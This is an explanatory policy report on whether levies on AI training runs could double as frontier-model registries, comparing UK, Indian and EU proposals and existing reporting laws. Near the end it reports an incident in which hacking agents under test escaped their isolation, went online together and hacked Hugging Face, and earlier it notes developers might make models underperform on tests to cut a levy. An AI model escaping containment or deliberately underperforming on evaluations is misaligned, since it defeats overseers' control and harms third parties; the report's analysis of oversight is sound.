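# Using a levy on AI training runs as a registry for frontier model oversight

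## What a training levy and a model registry are

A training-run levy is a compulsory charge that an AI developer would pay each time it trains, or substantially retrains, a model. The money would go to a collecting body, which would distribute it among the owners of copyrighted works. A model registry is an official record that a government keeps to know which AI models exist and which developers are responsible for them. The levy is a copyright policy and the registry is a safety policy, but both depend on developers telling someone outside the company what they have trained.

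*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026) proposes a training levy for the United Kingdom. Under a levy of this kind, a company that trains a large language model files a return describing the run and its data, and pays a sum that depends on the return. If it retrains the model on new material six months later, it files and pays again. Do these returns give the state the information it needs to oversee the model?

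The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models. They know least about the models that companies keep for internal use.

### Training runs, training compute and lineage

A large language model is a network of numerical weights, and training is the process of setting them. In pre-training, the developer runs vast amounts of text, images or audio through the network, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any particular task.

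Post-training then shapes the model. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits it with teaching models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after they release it, so anyone charging a levy on training runs has to decide where a run ends.

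Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled, with operations per second corresponding to the car's speed. If 20,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), multiplying the three figures gives a total of roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

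Deciding what to include in the sum is harder, and no agreed standard exists. Estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act counts everything meant to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The difference used to be small. Pre-training made up 90–99% of the total when legislators drafted the Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff.

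Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. Its best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a graduate-level science test and o1 scored 77%. Some of that gain came from letting the model work longer on each question, which uses no training compute. A levy return that reported o1's training compute exactly would have given almost no indication of the improvement.

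A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models and model outputs its developer used to build it. A developer can start from an existing model's weights or use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student, but Epoch AI points out that current rules typically count only the student's share. A regulator who saw only that figure would greatly underestimate the student's capabilities. Rightsholders have a similar problem, since a student's training data may contain none of the books its teacher was trained on.

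### Collecting societies, licences and levies

A collecting society licenses works for many rightsholders at once and distributes the money it collects. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) gives the example of a radio station that broadcasts hundreds of songs a day, each of which may belong to several composers, performers and labels. Bargaining with all of them would cost more than the licences are worth, so the society pools the rights, charges the station, monitors what it plays and divides the proceeds. Gervais and Finlay advocate this arrangement, and their publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, is in the business, but their description is standard.

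AI training raises the same difficulty with far more works. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has noted that training requires copies at several stages, beginning with web scraping. Copyright controls copying, but courts and legislatures have yet to settle when a developer needs permission for those copies. Where permission is needed, there are several ways to arrange payment, and they differ mainly in who can refuse permission.

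With a negotiated licence, the owner or the owner's collecting society agrees a price and can refuse to license. Collecting societies in Sweden, Britain and the United States have announced voluntary licences for AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) explains that such licences remain rare in the EU and cover only rightsholders who have heard of the scheme and joined it. Some countries extend the coverage through extended collective licensing. Once a society represents a substantial number of the owners in a category, the law applies its licence to the rest, who can usually opt out.

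Under a statutory licence, the law itself grants permission and the user pays a set fee, so authors cannot refuse. Wolters Kluwer sees a dilemma because international copyright treaties allow exceptions only in "certain special cases". A licence narrow enough to qualify would probably give developers too little legal certainty to be worth having. A broader one might breach the treaties, and would leave authors with a claim for money instead of a right to decide.

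A levy does not have to come with a licence. Some countries, for example, charge a private copying levy on blank discs or phone storage when the product is made or sold. It compensates composers, publishers and labels for home copying that nobody could monitor. A training-run levy could likewise be charged on its own, or developers could pay it in exchange for a statutory licence to train.

For oversight, the important difference between payment schemes is how much the payer has to report. A society that pays each songwriter by the number of plays needs a list of songs, while the collector of a levy on blank discs needs only a count of discs and never has to learn what anyone copied. A training levy would likewise provide only the facts that its formula uses and whatever else the law requires the developer to report. Legislators have barely begun to work out that formula. A European Parliament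 report calls for developers to pay but opposes a global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment, and Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* objects that this leaves open who pays and on what basis.

### What a model registry is for

Registries are an ordinary tool of government. Companies register so that courts know whom to serve with papers. Chemical makers in the EU register any substance they produce or import above one tonne a year. Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, later set out a detailed design for one. It proposed a national database of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so that officials could follow what the technology can do and find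 the models a rule applies to. According to the paper, running the database would also build expertise inside government and give lawmakers evidence for later rules.

Their registry would include any model that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10¹² parameters active in use. For models in fields such as biological design or cyber-attack, 10²³ FLOP would be enough. They chose these example values to be just above those of every model that then existed. Each entry would give the developer's legal identity and the model's size, compute, type of data, general architecture, security measures, results from any evaluations, and arrangements for monitoring after release.

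Developers would register a model before giving the public access, possibly long after training it. McKernon and colleagues rejected an earlier date because early figures are unreliable and many models are never released. They conceded that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it. Similar models could share an entry as a "family", but developers would make a full new submission when a version exceeded the best of its predecessors by, say, 20% in size, compute or data. They would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The main sanction would be to bar businesses from using unregistered models, and the second would be fines set as a percentage of turnover.

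The proposal asks for the amount and type of training data but, at first, not for its source or copyright status, an omission that matters for a levy. It anticipates strong resistance from developers, who treat their datasets as a competitive advantage and fear that a detailed account would expose them to lawsuits. It suggests that a registry might track copyright status later.

Since 2024, President Trump has revoked the executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, California has passed a frontier AI statute, and New York has opened a register of large developers, funded by the developers' fees.

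### The case for combining them, and the case against

Combining a levy with a registry would avoid duplicate work, because rightsholders and safety regulators both want to know about the same training run. A developer that has added up its compute and catalogued its data for one of them can send the same filing to the other. The stronger argument is that a levy can pay for its own auditors out of what it collects. McKernon and colleagues cite the American tax authority as a case where funding and the number of auditors limit enforcement. Few people outside government lose money when a registry entry is wrong, but publishers and musicians would lose levy income when a return understates a training run, which gives them a reason to demand an audit. Publishers and musicians would also ask where the training data came from, which the 2024 proposal left out.

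However, the levy and the registry serve different purposes, so a form designed for one may suit the other badly. A collecting society needs enough information to calculate the levy and divide the proceeds, but it does not need the results of a test for knowledge of bioweapons. Developers already have some reason to avoid a registry, since entries take time and may invite further regulation. A levy that rises with declared compute or data also gives them a financial reason to under-report, and a regulator that relied on the levy return would get figures that are too low. Even an honest return may omit information the regulator needs. As Epoch AI stresses, web search and coding tools make a model more capable after its training has finished, and a return about training would not cover them.

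### Five tests for a levy return

Which case is stronger depends largely on how legislators design the levy. A design can be judged on coverage, accuracy, timeliness, content and access.

Coverage is the share of safety-relevant models that appear in the returns. A high compute threshold gives poor coverage. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. The imaginary 90-day run described earlier would fall between the two thresholds.

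A levy would have its own gaps. A developer that had licensed all its data directly, or that trained only on old books and synthetic text, might owe nothing and therefore file nothing, no matter how dangerous its model was. But a levy due at training could improve on the 2024 registry by covering models that a company never releases to the public.

In their registry proposal, McKernon and colleagues would accept a compute figure within 10% of an independent assessment and a token count within 5% of the true value. This assumes that someone can make the independent assessment and that both parties count the same things. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, and generating that data took about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute budget, according to Epoch AI. The EU's rule counts such compute and the revoked American order did not, so truthful reports of phi-4's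 compute under the two rules could differ by more than 10%.

Any royalty system provides information late, because its periodic returns describe what has already happened. A developer that filed once a year could have a model in public use for months before anyone outside the company read about it in a return. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report every quarter and include their plans for the following six months, which an ordinary royalty return would not cover. A levy that required a filing at the start of each large run would come closer to that proposal, but it would have to rely on estimates, since nobody knows at that point how much fine-tuning will follow.

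A return has to include facts relevant to danger. Training compute and lineage are somewhat relevant. Capabilities, safeguards and incidents are more directly relevant, but none of them is needed to calculate royalties. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they can oversee their AI agents' actions, and how they allocate compute. Only compute allocation is close to what companies would have to report for a levy. Legislators could add the other questions to the form, but then auditors who specialize in accounts and usage records would have to check claims about the control of AI agents.

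The remaining question is whether a safety regulator may see the return and act on its contents. Laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. If they disclose it to a collecting society to set a payment, the law must specify who else may read it and for what purpose. McKernon and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their registry inside government, and warned that outsourcing such work creates conflicts of interest, citing Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. A collecting society has a clear conflict because it acts for rightsholders, some of whom may be suing the companies that file the returns.

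## Choosing what the levy is charged on

A levy return contains little beyond the information needed to calculate the charge, so the choice of levy base (the quantity on which the levy is charged) affects oversight as well as payment. Current proposals would charge for training, revenue from models, or the output models generate. Governments and companies have mostly favoured revenue, which would give a safety regulator the least information.

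### The records behind each base

A charge on training requires a rule for what counts as a run and a measure of its size. If the measure is compute, the developer has to log which chips it used and for how long, and assign those hours to particular models. If it is dataset size, the developer has to count tokens and decide how to treat text it fed through the model more than once. With either measure, the collector learns about a run even if nobody ever buys the resulting model, but gets no information about what happens to the model afterwards. It also may not learn which books the developer copied, since a charge per FLOP is the same for novels as for machine-generated text.

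A developer can calculate a charge on revenue from the accounts it already prepares for investors and tax inspectors. The difficult part is deciding how much of its income comes from AI when it adds a model to an existing product, such as a search engine or an office suite. The collector sees sales, perhaps by product, but doesn't need a compute figure, and can't tell from a company-wide total whether the developer did two training runs that year or two hundred. Models that earn nothing do not appear in the sales figures. A revenue charge covers models trained before the law took effect if they are still on sale, whereas a charge on training events would miss them until the developer retrained them.

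A charge on output requires the developer to count the tokens, images or songs that its models produce, or to add up their commercial value. Companies that sell access by the token already count tokens for billing. The collector can see which models are in service and how heavily customers use them, but not how the developer made them. A company that uses thousands of copies of an unreleased model for its own research generates a great deal of text but no sales. If the law counted output that developers use themselves, a regulator would have a sign of this internal use that neither the sales figures nor the training figures would provide.

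*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that a German position paper of 27 November 2026 suggests a narrower output base, moving payment away from training data and towards AI output that competes directly with human work. Collecting societies would pay owners who allow unrestricted training, and owners who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Germany has yet to settle how to calculate the fee or what "direct competition" means. Somebody would have to sort outputs by market, so that a generated news summary might count and a spreadsheet formula would not. The resulting records would contain some detail about what customers do but very little about the model.

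### Southampton's charge on training events

The University of Southampton proposal of March 2026 comes closest to a pure training-run levy. Javanshir and colleagues would first make it an infringement to train commercially on copyrighted works without a licence. Developers could agree terms directly with owners, and would pay a "creative sovereignty levy" for all other works, with one part for training and another for use.

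A "major training event", defined as "a discrete training or fine-tuning cycle that materially improves capability or commercial performance", triggers the first part. The example given is a company that builds a music generator from recordings, compositions and sheet music, much of it British. When the company begins its first training run, it reports the types and volumes of copyrighted material in aggregate and pays a sum that reflects the scale of the run. Fine-tuning the model on recent releases six months later counts as a second event.

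The size of the levy would depend on factors such as compute, dataset size and the model's capabilities. Javanshir and colleagues give no formula, weights or rate, so a legislator would have to supply them. The weights matter for oversight. A levy based on compute alone would have been small for OpenAI's o1, because its extra training used little compute, even though its abilities rose sharply. Adding capability to the formula would increase the charge for such a model. The collector would then need test results, which are much more useful to a safety regulator than token counts, but developers would have a financial reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

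The trigger, "materially improves capability", can cover a modest fine-tuning run that a fixed FLOP threshold would miss, but it leaves the first judgement to the developer, before anyone else has seen the model. Javanshir and colleagues expect companies to exploit any test, and want secondary regulation to define the classification and set penalties for getting it wrong.

The second part of the levy is a charge on inference, which is running a finished model to produce output. The charge would rise with the volume and commercial value of the output from a large-scale service, including services funded by advertising. Charging for both training and inference gives companies less reason to shift value from one to the other. Output that a developer uses only internally would not be charged, because the definition covers commercial services.

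An umbrella trust over the existing collecting societies would collect the money, and its trustees would owe legal duties to creators. A separate "audit utility" would receive and check the disclosures, in which the developer would have to distinguish, for example, between licensed datasets, web-crawled material, publishers' collections, users' contributions, and public-domain or openly licensed works. None of these example categories covers text written by another model. The utility would examine the developer's processes and controls without trying to reconstruct the dataset, and would publish its findings. Part of the levy would pay for this work. Separating the audit from collection would ease the collecting society's conflict of interest and give a safety regulator a more neutral partner.

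The timetable also suits a registry, because registration comes before collection. In the first 6 to 12 months, government would register systems in large-scale use, impose minimum transparency rules and set up the audit utility. It would start collecting the levy later, once the reporting categories and appeals were working. If it dropped the levy after the first stage, it would still have the register.

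The proposal does not make clear whether that register would include models kept inside the company. In the music example, the charge is due when training begins, but the duty to register applies to systems "made available at scale in the UK", and liability arises from commercial deployment there, wherever the training took place. This reduces the advantage of moving training abroad, but on a strict reading a company would not have to file a return for a model that never reaches British customers. To close the gap, Parliament would have to require any company that sells AI in the UK to file returns for all its major training events, including those for models it does not sell.

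### India's share of global revenue

India has the most detailed official plan. Its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. *One Nation One License One Payment* (DPIIT, 2025) sets out the committee majority's proposal. A mandatory blanket licence would let developers train on any copyrighted work they have lawful access to. Owners could not withhold their works, and developers could not use the licence to get around a paywall. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their gross global revenue from the resulting AI system.

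A government-appointed committee would set the percentage and reconsider it every three years, and the courts could review its decisions. DPIIT suggests no figure but cites an Indian precedent in which radio stations paid music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. Developers would owe nothing during training. The electronics ministry asked for a minimum revenue threshold, but most of the committee thought one unnecessary because a startup with little revenue would owe little anyway. The duty to pay would also apply to models already on the market.

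The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). Its members would be one organisation for each class of work, such as music or literature. Each organisation would pay royalties to creators who had registered their works, whether or not they were members of it.

Developers would file an "AI Training Data Disclosure Form" with at least three entries:

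- the category and sub-category of the data, such as text, images or music;
- its source, such as social media, online libraries or proprietary datasets;
- its nature, such as news, literature or entertainment.

DPIIT deliberately keeps the form "light touch". The total payment depends on revenue, so the form is mainly for dividing the money and helping owners spot unlawful access. The list omits compute, model size, capabilities and training dates. It looks too short even for dividing the money. CRCAT is supposed to divide royalties according to how heavily a developer used each class of work, so it needs to know the proportions. The creators' register would also record when each work appeared, so that nobody gets paid for a song written after the model was trained, but CRCAT cannot apply that rule without the training date.

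Under the plan, a developer that fine-tunes a model on news, for instance, would owe a royalty separate from the one due on the underlying model, and the money would go to owners of news. If a developer claims to have used only its own data and an owner sues, the developer has to prove the claim. DPIIT expects developers to be candid, because a royalty set at a fixed share of revenue gives them little reason to hide what data they used. But it also suggests reducing the rate in proportion to the share of proprietary data. At a standard rate of 2%, a developer that declared half its data proprietary would pay 1%, so developers would have good reason to overstate their proprietary share.

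Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented. It wanted an exception allowing commercial and non-commercial text and data mining without payment, provided the developer had lawful access and acted in good faith. Copyright owners could reserve openly accessible works through a machine-readable opt-out, and other works through contracts. There would be no royalty return under this approach.

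The committee promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, by February 2026. In October it had gone silent and the paper was still not ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, a court ruling has weakened the case for a licence. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that in July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Justice Amit Bansal held provisionally that the training fell within an existing exception, and thought it "economically unviable" to require licences from many sources. A blanket licence from a single body would meet his concern about many sources. But if the final judgment confirms that the exception applies, developers will not need a licence, and India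 would have to impose the payment as a plain levy.

### Europe's unsettled choice

The European Parliament came close to endorsing a levy on revenue but ultimately did not. In July 2025 Axel Voss, the member in charge of its report on copyright and AI, suggested an interim flat fee of 5–7% of generative AI companies' global turnover. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) pointed out that the draft did not specify whose revenue would count, or from which activities. Those choices could change the fee for a company such as Google many times over.

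The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution passed on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, opposes any global training licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Parliament favours voluntary collective licences for each sector and wants developers to respect an owner's refusal. It asks the European Commission to examine payment for past uses, and to propose a rebuttable presumption that a provider has used protected works if it has not fully met its transparency duties. Under this approach, a collecting society would receive information only from developers that signed a contract with it, and only what the contract required. Any wider reporting would have to come from the transparency duties.

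In the same month, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sector, and developers would get protection from liability for training on material accessible online. Individual creators would get no direct payment, so no one would need to trace whose work had gone into which model.

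Open Future, a research and advocacy group, had already proposed a levy on the revenue of services that use models trained on publicly available information. It argues that training reveals little about a model's economic value, which appears only when the model reaches the market. It also sees an advantage in removing the need for "granular transactional transparency", because the law would assume mass use of protected works. That simplification is sensible for copyright, but it removes the reports a safety regulator might have hoped to use. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), which Open Future published in November, sets out a more detailed mechanism that is tied to the training of models and builds on EU copyright and market-access law. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also calls for a levy, which would support a general fund for open information without giving owners a right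 to payment.

Both were contributing to a review that has yet to produce a bill. In May 2026, the Commission asked for evidence on "targeted" legislation, which it could propose in 2027 (Preiss, *EU moves toward AI-copyright overhaul as creators, tech groups clash*, 2026). A second consultation opened on 29 September, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries led by Germany were calling for rules that would require AI companies to pay creators. What those payments would be charged on is still undecided.

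A draft EU article in a study for the European Parliament, which DPIIT quotes, would suit a registry better than most. It defines training to include retraining, fine-tuning and any other process that uses protected works to adjust a model's parameters. Payment would depend on the scale of use, the nature of the works and the commercial value of the model, so a collector would need some information about training as well as sales. But a student model trained only on another model's output might escape the levy if that output did not count as a protected work.

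### Three models and one product

A hypothetical case shows how much the base matters. A developer trains three models in a year. The 90-day run described earlier, of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, produces Model A, which the developer keeps for internal use. The developer then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Model B, a small model, largely on A's outputs. It sells B to customers, who pay $650 million and generate 65 trillion tokens with it. Model C is A after another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which has made it good at AI research. Only the developer's staff use C.

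Suppose the law sets one of three rates: $200,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, 2% of revenue, or 20 cents per million tokens sold. The three runs add up to 65 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each rate produces a bill of $13 million. Rightsholders as a group would have no reason to prefer one to another. The collector, however, would learn very different things:

| Levy base | Model A (large, internal) | Model B (small, on sale) | Model C (fine-tuned from A, internal) |
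|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, all runs | Date and compute | Date and compute | Date and compute |
| Compute, runs above 10²⁵ FLOP only | Date and compute | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training events, with compute, data size and capability | Date, compute, data volume, test results | The same | The same, if the developer admits a material gain |
| Revenue, with India's form | Nothing | Revenue; category, source and nature of data | Nothing |
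| Output sold | Nothing | Volume or value of output | Nothing |
| All output, including internal use | Volume of text generated to train B | Volume of output | Volume of internal use |
| Southampton proposal, if duties begin with UK deployment | Nothing | Training return, data sources, output | Nothing |

A safety regulator would probably worry most about C. The revenue return would omit C, and a compute return with a high threshold would too, because C's own training run was small. C would appear only in returns that covered small runs or internal output.

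None of these bases would by itself record that B and C descend from A, so the form would need a separate question about descent. India's form might list a "proprietary dataset" as a source for B, but that would at best hint at the link to A. The same entry could also reduce the levy. If A's outputs made up 80% of B's training data and the developer could count them as proprietary, India's proportional reduction would lower the rate from 2% to 0.4% and the payment from $13 million to $2.6 million.

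### Objections to compulsory licensing

A levy that comes with a statutory licence must pass the "three-step test" in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Exceptions must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The first step is harder to meet because almost any work can end up in a training set. Wolters Kluwer responds that private copying exceptions also affect huge numbers of works and have survived, so precision about the permitted use may matter more than the number of works.

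On the second step, the legal scholar Martin Senftleben argues that the revenue attributable to any one work in a vast dataset is too small to count as normal exploitation. That holds if the licence covers only the copying done in training. But models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, and a Munich court found in a case against OpenAI that this can infringe copyright. A training-only licence would leave developers exposed to such claims. A licence that also covered output would protect them, but it would let the model compete with the works, which would make the second step harder to pass.

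Under the third step, creators object most strongly to losing the right to refuse. Senftleben thinks fair payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice where authors keep an opt-out. A statutory licence removes the opt-out, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that any sum makes up for that. DPIIT replies that the right to refuse mostly benefits large companies, since small creators rarely know how to opt out and cannot tell whether a developer has complied. It adds that widespread refusals would leave models with narrower and more biased data. DPIIT describes the practical problem fairly, but its reply will not satisfy an author who objects to the use itself. In Spain, authors' organisations opposed even a milder scheme, a draft decree of November 2024 on extended collective licensing. The government withdrew it after two months, according to Wolters Kluwer.

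The Southampton levy would cover only works without a direct licence. This would soften the objection by preserving some freedom to contract, and it would keep developers that have already bought licences from paying twice. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to show which data it had licensed and from whom, which would create records that a simple levy would not.

Another complaint is that the money may go to the wrong people. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports the Amsterdam finding that licence fees go to rightsholders, who are often publishers or labels rather than authors. The trust and the Indian register of works are meant to address this, but neither changes what a developer has to report.

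Economists disagree about the effects on everyone else. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, starts from the idea that AI stays valuable only if people keep producing fresh work. Let *r* be the royalty as a share of AI revenue *R*, and let *τ* be the share of the royalty that administration absorbs. The pool that reaches creators is then

*F* = (1 − *τ*) × *r* × *R*.

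The best rate is the lowest *r* at which *F* covers the extra cost of maintaining the supply of new works. A higher rate mainly raises prices for users. Peukert still advises regulators to err slightly on the high side, because a rate that is too low lets the training data become outdated, which harms society more than a small overpayment would.

In Peukert's model, a statutory licence produces total benefits of $98.8 billion a year, compared with $84.6 billion for a licensing market in which both sides have equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion for a free exception, and $73.9 billion for an exception with an opt-out. Creators might still prefer the market, where they would be $32.2 billion better off after their costs. They would be only $3 million better off under the statutory licence, which by design pays them just enough to keep working. Peukert stresses that the numbers illustrate how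 the model works and are not policy advice.

His result also depends on low administrative costs, which he puts at $243 million. When *τ* is high, the best royalty can fall towards zero. Detailed safety reporting would add to these costs, so a government that wanted it might do better to pay for it separately than to take the money out of creators' royalties. Peukert wants developers to systematically disclose their training data and how often they retrain their models, because regulators need both to set the rate. A charge on training events would supply the retraining figure automatically.

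*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. Without compensation, the platform has to ensure that the weaker creator still makes sales, because otherwise she would leave and take her training data with her. Once the platform must share AI revenue with her, it can raise the price of human work, lose all her customers to AI images and still keep her data. Both creators are better off and total surplus rises, but consumers and the platform are worse off.

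The result depends on the creator being able to withdraw her data. Under India's licence she could not, so even without compensation a developer would have no reason to protect her sales. The model is therefore a better guide to voluntary schemes on creative platforms than to a national levy. It does show that a payment meant to compensate creators can change what they do for a living.

The objection most relevant to a training-run levy is Senftleben's argument that upfront payment imposes costs at the wrong stage and may hold back innovation. DPIIT also fears that upfront payment would favour large companies over startups. A size threshold would spare most startups, but a large developer would still pay for experiments that failed. A levy on revenue wouldn't charge for those experiments, which is its main attraction but also the reason it reveals so little about training.

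Legislators could avoid the dilemma by separating the duty to file from the duty to pay. A developer would file a return whenever it trained a model above some size or level of capability, but would owe money only once it had revenue. Because the compute figure on the return would not affect anyone's income, developers would have one less reason to understate it, but rightsholders would no longer have a reason to check it.

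## What safety regulators need reported and what the law already collects

If a legislator separates the duty to file a levy return from the duty to pay, the return can include questions that aren't needed to calculate royalties. Safety regulators already receive some of this information under other laws, and collecting it again would add cost and produce two versions of each figure. The return should add only questions about information that regulators need and that existing law does not require anyone to report.

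### What a regulator has to decide, and when

The simplest item is the developer's identity: its legal name, its owners and a person who will answer questions. A regulator needs this first because it has to find a company before it can question or fine it.

Notice of a planned training run lets the regulator ask how the developer will protect the weights from theft and arrange for people to test the model. This notice is useful weeks or months before the run but has little use afterwards. Notice of a finished run shows that a new model exists, even if no one outside the company can use it. The amount of training compute helps the regulator decide which models to examine first and whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. A forecast is enough at the start, and the developer can report the measured total when training ends.

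Training data matters for safety for different reasons than it does for copyright. A safety regulator wants to know whether the developer left in material such as papers on engineering viruses, and whether the training set included test questions, which would make the model's scores misleading. The regulator needs this information before it interprets any test results.

Lineage shows how far a problem may have spread. Suppose someone discovers a backdoor in Model A from the earlier example. The regulator has days to decide whether to warn customers of Model B, which the developer trained on A's outputs. It can decide in time only if the developer recorded the link when it trained B.

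Capability test results and descriptions of safeguards help a regulator judge whether a model is safe enough to release, or to use widely inside the company that developed it. The regulator has to consider them together, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen may be acceptable if its safeguards work. It needs both before the model goes into use, and again after the developer fine-tunes the model or gives it new tools.

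Regulators need separate reports on companies' internal use of models. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, and had switched off the usual safeguards. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face. A regulator that receives reports only when models are released would have had no record of the research model. To decide whether a company should tighten its controls, regulators need reports before heavy internal use begins and every few months after that.

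Incident reports are the most urgent. Officials may have to warn other companies within hours, which rules out any periodic return.

### Training runs and compute

Among the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act requires a compute figure before training has finished. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

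The Commission's guidelines extend this duty to the planning phase, because companies have to allocate chips to a large run in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base enforcement on them. This is a valuable precedent for a levy, because large developers selling in Europe already have to forecast their compute and show how they calculated it, which is most of the work a levy on compute would require.

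The duty falls on providers, meaning companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act's recitals generally exclude models used purely for internal processes. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own research and have a good argument that it has no duty to the Commission.

The United States had a broader rule for about 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing industry. The order required companies to report planned and ongoing training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

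President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Officials could have used these reports to check a developer's declared compute against the machines available to it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports.

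State law has not replaced those reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But it uses that number only in the definition and does not require developers to report their own totals. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and does not require the totals either. An official who receives a report under either law can infer that the model's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much.

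The developer of Models A, B and C would have no duties under either state's frontier law. Its largest model, C, has used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is below the compute threshold in both laws, so the developer's $650 million in revenue makes no difference. In Europe, A and C exceed the notification threshold but are never put on the market. B is on sale, and its status under the EU rules depends on the models it was derived from.

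### Training data and lineage

When the Commission decides whether a distilled or compressed model is general-purpose, it counts the compute used for the original model as well as the smaller version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If it applied the same approach to the systemic-risk threshold and treated B as a version of A, A's 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count toward B's total, and the developer would have to notify the Commission after all. The Commission would therefore need a record of where B came from.

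That record becomes more complicated when other companies modify the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a company that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider, judged mainly by compute, but that its obligations cover only the modification. If three companies fine-tune a model in turn, its full history may be spread across four companies' files.

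Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation. The guidelines generally treat models as general-purpose from about 10²³ FLOP, so this duty covers far more models than the notification duty. The documentation must describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the type and origin of its training data, how the provider obtained and filtered that data, and the compute and time used for training. This is close to what an ideal levy return would contain, but the company only has to hand it over if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

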